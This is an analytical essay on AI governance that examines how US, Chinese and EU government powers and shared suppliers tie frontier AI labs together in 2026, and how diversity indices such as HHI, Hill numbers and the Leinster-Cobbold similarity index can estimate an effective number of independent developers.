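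On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies instead of to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, had asked for the limit. Altman told OpenAI's employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the long-term default but described it as the best route to a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch by 8 July.

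OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and no law required it, but the decision came two weeks after Commerce had shown what could happen to a lab that declined a similar request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both conclude that the voluntary programme works like a licence, though the two think tanks are on different sides of American politics. An article in Just Security adds that companies often join voluntary schemes for their own benefit, and that this one could give both the White House and the industry more power.

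Between 26 and 30 June, the government was restricting the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies have separate owners, data centres and base models, but this did not affect who could use the newest models that week.

The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered and whether a participating lab could share models with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.) If the terms prevented sharing, the American government could also decide whether institutes such as Britain's AISI could test American models before release.

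### The NSA and cryptography research

In the latest case, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 to pause unreleased cryptography research and leave anything further to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The labs had told the government about weaknesses they had found. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), published on 5 December, they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

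The two rivals' joint reply can be cited as evidence for or against their independence. By answering together, they made it harder for the government to punish one of them for refusing. But they also adopted the same policy on the same day, so a mistake in that policy would affect both.

### What the law allows

Export controls let Commerce stop a release quickly, but the June letter relied on two new legal interpretations. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Commerce had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power yet.

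Representative Sam Liccardo's office raised similar questions in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Commerce's export-control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter. Such cases are hard to win because the Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal authority. But the controls lasted less than three weeks, so a lab could suffer most of the damage before a court ruled. If courts accepted Commerce's interpretation, the department could send the same letter to all five leading American labs at once.

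Export controls restrict what a lab may share with foreigners, but they do not let the government make a lab build something or hand over its weights. To do that, officials have considered using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before other customers'. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public statement on 26 February that the Pentagon had threatened to use this law to force Anthropic to drop its two restrictions.

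The Defense Production Act would apply to every American lab and could also affect their suppliers, because it lets the president allocate scarce materials, services and facilities. In principle, the government could divert data-centre capacity from one lab to another. It could also sponsor agreements among competitors and protect the participants from antitrust lawsuits, which would make it easier to merge several projects.

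Nobody knows whether the Defense Production Act would let the government remove a model's safeguards. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who refuses its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its ban on autonomous weapons is one of those terms, and that a model trained without safeguards is a product it doesn't sell. The government could reply that it wants only the existing Claude, for a lawful use. The Supreme Court's best-known precedent on seizing private industry favours the companies. In 1952 the Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

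Procurement law is formally weaker because it only lets the government stop buying. Its force depends on how much the government and its contractors spend, and a wealthy lab can refuse, as Anthropic did.

Free-speech law may also protect developers that publish open weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system protect them in case they are. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate such models. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, but Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

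### China's powers over its labs

Chinese law gives the state broader powers over labs, with fewer ways to resist. Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 28 allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work. Article 8 requires intelligence agencies to respect people's lawful rights, and lawyers disagree about how much a company must do when an agency asks for help. Under the 2021 Data Security Law, companies must cooperate when police or state-security agencies properly request data, and may not give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without approval.

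China also has a published approval system for public AI services. Since August 2023, a company whose service could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. More than 300 generative AI services had registered by the end of 2024. The rules focus on content, for example by banning material that endangers state power, and don't cover models that a lab uses only for its own research. Chinese labs know in advance that they need approval, whereas Anthropic had already released its models when it learned in June that it needed a licence.

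The state also owns small stakes that carry unusual rights. In 2021 a state-backed fund bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and received one of its three board seats. The *Financial Times* reported a similar 1% stake in an Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023. Stakes this small would barely change the result of the formula for shared investors. Both subsidiaries work in media and online content, so these stakes do not show that the state directs either company's AI research. The state has a more direct link to Z.ai, since funds belonging to several city governments invested in it in 2025.

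Officials have also intervened in staff travel and deals. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear they might reveal secrets. The Information reported a month later that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. In January 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce announced a review of Meta's purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents with Chinese founders.

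The clearest case of one instruction reaching several developers came in September 2025. The *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told the country's largest technology companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to stop testing and ordering a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. An American lab could sue over an instruction like this. Chinese companies can sue government agencies too, but the law bars suits over acts of state in defence and foreign affairs, and no leading Chinese AI lab appears to have brought a public case over its models.

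Public silence does not prove that Chinese labs always obey. They may bargain in private, and some have found ways to leave, as Manus did when it moved its headquarters to Singapore before Meta bought it. City governments that fund rival labs also have different interests from one another and from Beijing. Still, nothing in the public record resembles Anthropic's open refusal of the Pentagon's terms, so it makes more sense to count the Chinese labs as one unit than to count the American labs as one.

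### The EU can block sales but not command the labs

The EU's influence comes from its market, because only one of the 12 developers on the list, Mistral, is based in the EU. Since enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began in August 2026, the European Commission has been able, under Article 93, to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a company that ignores the request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If Anthropic's revenue were $11.6 billion every quarter, as it was in the second quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $1.4 billion.

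That is a serious penalty, but an American lab could avoid further trouble by leaving the European market, and still train the model and sell it elsewhere. The EU cannot reach a lab's American staff, data centres or unreleased models, so its power to withdraw a product gives little protection against a dangerous system that a lab uses internally. Meta also resisted European pressure in July 2025, when it publicly refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models.

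The American controls in June reached further. They cut off European customers' access to Fable 5, and the EU had no power to make Anthropic restore it. The EU can therefore act as an additional check on American labs' sales, but it cannot protect those labs from their own government.

### Do labs under one government behave as one?

The American labs were fairly easy to restrict. Anthropic disabled two models on the day it received a legal order, and OpenAI limited a release when officials asked. The heads or senior officers of all five leading American labs signed the White House safety accord in September. An order that only requires labs to stop or delay something is easy to obey for a few weeks and dangerous to defy, so the five labs count as nearly one developer for this kind of order.

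The developers behaved more separately when officials asked for help that a lab found objectionable. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, lost government business and sued the government. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, and trade groups that represent much of the industry also filed in its support. A single national project would have had no outside rivals whose staff could file such a brief.

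However, Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting what it wanted, because OpenAI and xAI agreed. Suppose each of five labs independently has a 20% chance of refusing an improper order. If the plan needs every lab, a single refusal stops it, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. But if the government needs only one supplier, the plan fails only if all five refuse, which has a 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, chance of happening.

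Treating labs unequally also has mixed effects. Commerce sent Anthropic a binding letter but sent OpenAI a request. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the letter as another attempt to hurt a company the administration dislikes. The Center for American Progress, though highly critical, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. A government that favours some labs over others is not running them as a single project, and a lab that loses favour has less reason to stay quiet. But punishing one lab can make the others more obedient. If the punishment lowered each lab's chance of refusing from 20% to 5%, the chance that at least one of the five would refuse would fall from 67% to 23%.

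A lab in another country is less exposed to this pressure. While Anthropic's models were offline in June, customers could still run Chinese open-weight models, and no American agency could switch off existing copies of them.

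## How can overlapping developers be turned into one effective number?

Most ties between developers are partial. Anthropic rents chips from Google and SpaceX but makes its own decisions, and the American labs obey some government requests and refuse others. Neither counting such labs separately nor merging them into one reflects a partial tie. Ecologists have the same problem when they count related species, and have developed indices that allow for degrees of overlap. The effective number 1/HHI belongs to the same family of indices.

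### Hill numbers

The ecologist Mark Hill showed in 1973 that several common ways of counting the species in a habitat are versions of one formula. For labs with shares p₁ to pₙ, the Hill number of order q is:

D = (p₁^q + p₂^q + … + pₙ^q)^(1 ÷ (1 − q))

The order q sets how much small labs count. At q = 0 every share becomes 1, so the formula gives the number of labs. At q = 2 it gives 1/HHI, which political scientists call the Laakso-Taagepera index, after Markku Laakso and Rein Taagepera, who proposed it in 1979 for comparing party systems. A parliament in which two parties hold 45% of the seats each and a third holds 10% has about 2.4 effective parties. As q grows without limit, the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but as q approaches 1 the result approaches the exponential of the Shannon entropy (a measure of how hard it is to guess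 which lab a randomly chosen chip belongs to).

Five equal labs give 5 at every order, so the spread between the orders shows how unequal the labs are. The table applies the formula to median estimates of the five leading American labs' compute use at the end of 2025. Their shares are 28% for OpenAI, 26% for Google DeepMind, 19% for Anthropic, 16% for Meta and 10% for SpaceXAI. The last column adds Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

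| Order | What the number is | Five American labs | With three Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of labs | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | Exponential of the Shannon entropy | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1/HHI | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| Infinite | 1 ÷ largest share | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The Chinese figures are guesses because Epoch AI has so far covered only American labs, whose industry it knows better. The table gives each Chinese lab 60,000 H100-equivalents, a twentieth of Anthropic's capacity and roughly what MiniMax's and Z.ai's 2025 spending suggests. On that assumption, the three newcomers raise the plain count by 3 but 1/HHI by less than 0.3, because HHI squares each lab's share, and 1% squared is 0.01%.

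The best order depends on the purpose. Order 2 suits questions about market power, since a seller with 1% of the market does little to hold down anyone's prices. Order 0 is better for a catastrophe that any one developer could cause, because a small lab could cause it too, though in that case a higher number means more risk. If the worry is that insiders at the biggest lab will seize power, the infinite order is the closest fit.

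### What are the shares shares of?

The choice of weight and the choice of which labs to include each change the effective number more than the choice of order does. All figures in this table are for order 2.

| Weight | Who is included | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, end of 2025 | Five American labs | 4.5 |
| Compute | The same five and three Chinese labs, each as big as SpaceXAI | 6.7 |
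| Compute | Every user of AI chips in the world | Up to 48 |
| Revenue, autumn 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.9–2.0 |
| Revenue | The same two and six Chinese firms | 2.3–2.4 |
| Revenue, mid-2026 | The whole generative AI industry | Up to 5.3 |
| App users, mid-2026 | ChatGPT and Gemini | 2.0 |
| Months behind the leader, December 2026 | Eight developers | 3.0–6.9 |

The figure of 48 is arithmetically correct but useless as a count of frontier developers, because including everyone who owns a chip makes the frontier look less concentrated when nothing there has changed. By Epoch AI's estimates, most of the world's AI chips are probably used by others, not the five labs. If the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the five labs used about 31% of them. Counting all chips therefore divides each lab's share by about three, which cuts the sum of squared shares to a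 ninth or less. The remaining chips add almost nothing back if they belong to a great many small users.

An effective number based on revenue depends on how each company records its sales. Anthropic reported annualised revenue of about $81 billion at the end of October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*), and OpenAI's was $50 billion at the end of November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full $100 and lists the cloud company's cut as an expense, whereas OpenAI books only its own share of some partner sales. OpenAI's figure would be $70 billion if it recorded sales as Anthropic does (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*). That 40% increase moves the effective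 number only from 1.9 to 2.0, because the effective number for two firms can't go above 2.

Which firms are included matters more. In the Epoch AI article *An update on AI's most important number*, You and Bye (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion and Anthropic's at $65 billion in the summer. They also cite an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that the whole generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June. OpenAI and Anthropic have 23% and 37% of that total, which raises the effective number to at most 5.3. A revenue index is also hard to apply to Google DeepMind and Meta's lab, because their models help their parent companies sell advertising and other services.

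User numbers give a different ranking again. TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026) reported ChatGPT's milestone in June, and Gemini reached the same level in August, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'Gemini Is Our Fastest-Growing Product Ever'*. Two equal apps give an index of 2. But many people use both, so the apps aren't splitting a fixed total of users. The count also leaves out Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and earns more than OpenAI.

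To weight developers by capability, one has to turn each lag into a weight. A simple way is to let the weight halve after a fixed number of months:

weight = 2^(−lag ÷ half-life)

The table uses lags of zero for Anthropic, one month each for OpenAI and Google, three for Moonshot, six for Amazon, and nine each for Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek. The Moonshot and Amazon lags are rounded measurements, and the other non-zero lags are guesses within the ranges found earlier. The effective number is 3.0 with a half-life of one month, 4.3 with two months and 6.9 with six months. The half-life is a judgement about how quickly a lag makes a developer irrelevant, so a capability index has the same problem as a cut-off of three, six or twelve months, but the problem is harder to see.

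### The published indices

Economists and computer scientists have published several indices of AI concentration. The indices differ by more than a factor of ten, mostly because they use different weights.

| Index | Weight | HHI (maximum 10,000) | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akimitsu, July 2026 | Usage on OpenRouter | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Akimitsu, 2025 | Number of frontier models per developer | about 490 | about 20 |
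| Akimitsu, 2026 | Number of frontier models per country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Du, early 2026 | Market share | 2,086 | 4.8 |
| Cen and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Documented business ties involving AI models | about 360 | 27.6 |

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration in every layer of the industry, from minerals to models. The main figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a company that gives software developers one standard way to call hundreds of models (*Demand for LLMs*, 2025). OpenRouter's data don't include people who use the ChatGPT app or firms that buy directly from Anthropic. Its customers are clearly not typical, since Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter in July, far more than their makers' small share of AI revenue would suggest. *Demand for LLMs* also notes that a few apps dominate the platform, so a single large customer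 that switches models could change the concentration figure.

Akimitsu's figure of 490 comes from counting releases. The sample has 164 "frontier" models for 2025, five times as many as the 33 models that Epoch AI had found above 10^25 FLOP by the middle of that year, so it must include many small ones. A developer that releases ten minor models counts ten times as much as one that releases a single excellent model. The country figure is less affected by this problem because it adds up all the releases in each country. Its effective number of 1.8 is close to the 1.9 that comes from treating each government as one unit among the eight developers within a year of the leader. But the country figure is based on only 23 models released by July.

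In Du (2026), *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, the HHI falls from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 three years later, while OpenAI's share drops from 65% to 34%. The direction is plausible, but the market shares are hard to trace to a source, because the three datasets Du lists cover prices and model features and none records sales.

The index in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) is based on each company's share of the business links reported in public documents. The researchers started from 36 model providers and used a language model to extract partnerships, sales and investments from the documents. They count a link again in each month that a document mentions it, so a company that is often in the news looks bigger. The part of the index for AI models also covers 1,204 companies, most of which only buy or resell models. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that weighting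 by revenue would probably show more concentration.

Akimitsu and Du compare their results with different cut-offs from the American merger guidelines. From 2010, the guidelines classed a market as highly concentrated if its HHI was above 2,500, which is equivalent to 4 effective firms. In 2023 the cut-off was lowered to 1,800, or about 5.6 effective firms. Du uses the old cut-off and calls the market moderately concentrated, although its HHI of 2,086 makes it highly concentrated under the current one. The five American labs' HHI by compute, about 2,220, also falls between the two cut-offs.

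Neither cut-off is much use for counting independent developers. Competition agencies designed them to pick out mergers that might raise prices, and economists distrust them even for that. Akimitsu cites Carl Shapiro's argument that a market may be concentrated simply because efficient firms have won customers. An HHI of 1,800 has no known relation to the chance that a rival notices a backdoor, and compute at the end of 2025 isn't a market in which buyers choose between labs.

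### Allowing for overlap

All these indices assume that two labs with different names have nothing in common. In Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold, *Measuring diversity* (2012), the complaint is that conventional indices rate six species of barnacle as no less diverse than six dramatically different species. Leinster and Cobbold, both mathematicians, added a similarity Z for every pair of species, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Their index of order 2, applied to labs, is:

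D = 1 ÷ Σ pᵢ × pⱼ × Zᵢⱼ

The sum runs over every pair of labs in both directions, including each lab paired with itself, for which Z is 1. It equals the average overlap between the labs that use two chips picked at random. If different labs have no overlap, only pairs of chips from the same lab count, and the sum is the ordinary HHI.

Even a modest overlap greatly reduces the effective number. If every pair of the five American labs overlaps by the same amount z, the sum is HHI + z × (1 − HHI). With an overlap of 0.2, that is 0.222 + 0.2 × 0.778 = 0.378, and the effective number falls from 4.5 to about 2.6. It falls to about 1.6 with an overlap of 0.5, and to exactly 1 with an overlap of 1. *Spread* (2012), a mathematical paper that builds on the index, notes that the index always lies between 1 and the number of units.

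If every pair of labs overlaps by the same amount z, the index can never exceed 1/z, so at 0.2 even a thousand labs would count for fewer than five. When the shares are equal, the formula becomes n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × z). Hossain and colleagues used the same formula to turn the correlation between AI judges into a number of independent judges, so for shared errors, researchers can estimate Z from data. The study found an average correlation of 0.56 among three frontier models. If that held for all five labs, they would count as about 1.5.

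The overlaps for other risks are harder to measure. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a book by Leinster, suggests listing a number of traits and taking the similarity of two species to be the fraction that both have or both lack. This works badly for dependence, since lacking the same supplier does not expose two labs to the same refusal. Suppose the traits are six cloud suppliers: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google and SpaceX. OpenAI and Anthropic share four of them, which gives a similarity of 0.67. Two labs that each used a single, different supplier would also score 0.67, because both lack the other four.

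A better definition of overlap for this purpose is the chance that a failure affecting lab i also affects lab j. Like independence, overlap has to be defined for a particular kind of failure. For Anthropic and SpaceXAI, it might be 0.3 for a loss of computing power, 0.6 for a government order and close to 0 for an agreement to raise prices.

### A matrix for compute supply

The matrix below is for a refusal or accident at a company that runs data centres. It combines 2025 compute shares with 2026 contracts.

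| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Meta | SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Anthropic | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 |

The diagonal entries are 1 by definition. The other entries are judgements, though known contracts give some basis for the zeros and for the order of the rest. OpenAI and Anthropic get the highest overlap because four cloud companies serve both. Anthropic rents a lot from Google and SpaceX, so it gets 0.3 with each of their labs. Google also rents from SpaceX, but could easily manage without it. The zeros for Meta are probably slightly too low, because Epoch AI treats Meta as owning its chips, but Meta may also rent some.

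With these entries the effective number is about 3.1. Halving every overlap would raise it to 3.6, and doubling every overlap would lower it to 2.3. Anthropic accounts for most of the drop from 4.5. It uses 19% of the five labs' compute, but the average overlap between one of its chips and a randomly chosen chip is 0.42, the highest of any lab. Meta's average is just its own share, 0.16. Leinster and Cobbold call this average the "ordinariness" of a species.

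The matrix can also be asymmetric, which suits these ties. An accident at Google's data centres would hurt Anthropic badly, while one at an Amazon site used by Anthropic would hardly affect Google DeepMind. At order 2, however, the formula multiplies the entries for both directions by the same pair of shares, so only their average matters. Entries of 0.3 each way give the same result as 0.5 one way and 0.1 the other.

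A different failure in the same supply chain would require a different matrix. If TSMC stopped making chips, every American lab would stop growing at once, so all the entries would be close to 1, and so would the effective number.

### A matrix for jurisdiction

When the risk is a government order, every pair of the five American labs has the same overlap. If that overlap is 0.6, the five count as about 1.5 independent labs, half as many as when the risk is to compute supply, although their shares are the same in both cases.

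Adding Chinese labs makes a bigger difference here than for compute, because they answer to another government. Without reliable compute figures for China, it is simplest to weight equally the five American and three Chinese developers that were within 12 months of the leader in December 2026. The matrix then needs only three numbers besides its diagonal entries.

| Overlap between two different labs | American lab | Chinese lab |
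|---|---|---|
| American lab | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chinese lab | 0.1 | 0.9 |

All three numbers are judgements. The 0.6 is a compromise, because Anthropic and OpenAI accepted the restrictions on releases within days but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Chinese labs get 0.9 because none has openly refused an order from Beijing. The 0.1 allows for American control over the chips that some Chinese labs want to buy.

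The effective number is about 2.3. For a simple order to stop or delay something, it would make more sense to set the overlap to 1 within each country and 0 between countries, which gives 1.9, the same as a plain count by government. For an order that many labs would find objectionable, the American overlap might be 0.3, which would give 2.9. Averaging the compute and jurisdiction matrices into one number would be a mistake, because the result would not describe any failure that could happen.

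### Merging labs into groups

A simpler method is to decide which labs depend on each other, group them, and calculate the ordinary index for the groups. Grouping is right when a tie is all or nothing, as when one owner controls two labs. It also avoids inventing decimals for how closely labs are tied, and people can argue about each grouping on the facts.

When developers overlap only partially, the result depends heavily on the threshold for merging them. If two developers count as one only when their overlap in the compute matrix is at least 0.5, none merge and the effective number stays at 4.5. At 0.4, OpenAI and Anthropic merge, and the number drops to 3.0. At 0.3, Anthropic also merges with Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, which leaves one group with 84% of the compute and Meta with the rest, and the number drops to 1.4. OpenAI and SpaceXAI are then in the same group because both are linked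 to Anthropic, although the matrix gives them no overlap with each other. The similarity index gives 3.1 and has no threshold at which the number jumps.

An algorithm can choose the groups, but they may not show which developers are independent. Cen and colleagues used one that groups organisations that share many of the same partners. It placed OpenAI with Microsoft, AMD and Oracle, Anthropic with Amazon and Palantir, and Google and Meta in two further groups. It put DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei together in a single group, which fits the view that the Chinese labs are closer to being one unit than the American labs are. But the algorithm counts documented ties without weighing their strength, so a partnership mentioned in a press release counts as much as a contract that could shut a lab down. It put Google and Anthropic in separate groups even though their tie is one of the strongest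 in the industry.

### Where the index misleads

When one company wins customers, its competitors' market shares fall, but a better model from Anthropic doesn't make Gemini any less capable. Shares of capability, like percentage gaps, also depend on an arbitrary choice of where the scale starts. On Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, Anthropic's 368 points and Moonshot's 337 give almost equal shares and an effective number of 2.0 for the two. If we count only the points above 300, a level that older models had reached, the scores become 68 and 37, and the effective number falls to 1.8.

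An index based on shares also undervalues a small lab that could expose wrongdoing. In a legislature where two parties have 49% of the seats each and a third has 2%, the Laakso-Taagepera index is about 2.1, yet any two parties can form a majority, so the smallest has as much bargaining power as the others. Similarly, a lab with 1% of the compute may have the staff to show that a rival's system is unsafe.

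Moving to order 0 doesn't solve this, because it gives every lab the same weight only when the labs don't overlap. At order 0, a lab contributes its share divided by its ordinariness. If every pair overlaps by 0.2, a lab with 1% of the compute has an ordinariness of about 0.21 and contributes about 0.05. Adding the three Chinese labs then raises the order-0 number from 2.7 to 2.8, whereas without overlap it would rise from 5 to 8. For detecting wrongdoing, it is better to list the labs that are competent to look and free to speak than to calculate an index.

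The index can also make a group of labs look safer than it is, because it averages over pairs. Take the five equal labs from the beta-factor example, each with a 10% chance of failing and a fifth of that chance coming from a shared cause. With an overlap of 0.2, they are worth 5 ÷ 1.8, or about 2.8 labs. But all five fail together 2% of the time, and the number of fully independent labs that would give the same risk is:

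ln 0.02 ÷ ln 0.1 ≈ 1.7

Someone who assumed there were 2.8 independent labs would expect them all to fail about 0.2% of the time, roughly a tenth of the actual rate.

Two arrangements can have the same pairwise overlaps but differ in how many labs one supplier's refusal to sell can affect. Suppose three equal labs each get half their chips from one supplier and half from another. In the first arrangement, three suppliers each serve a different pair of labs. In the second, one supplier serves all three labs, and each lab gets its other half from a supplier of its own. Every pair of labs shares half its supply in both cases, so the index is 3 ÷ 2 = 1.5 for both. But one supplier's refusal affects two labs in the first arrangement and can affect all three in the second.

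The real supply chain gets closer to the second arrangement further upstream. Akimitsu puts the HHI at 1,410 for cloud services (about 7 effective suppliers), 4,174 for the memory used in AI chips (about 2.4), 8,100 for advanced chip packaging, where TSMC has about 90% of the market (about 1.2), and close to 10,000 for ASML's EUV machines (about 1). The average over these layers is about 3, but a lab that needs all of them still depends almost entirely on ASML for EUV machines. Any effective number for developers should therefore come with a second figure, the largest number of labs that one refusal or accident could stop.
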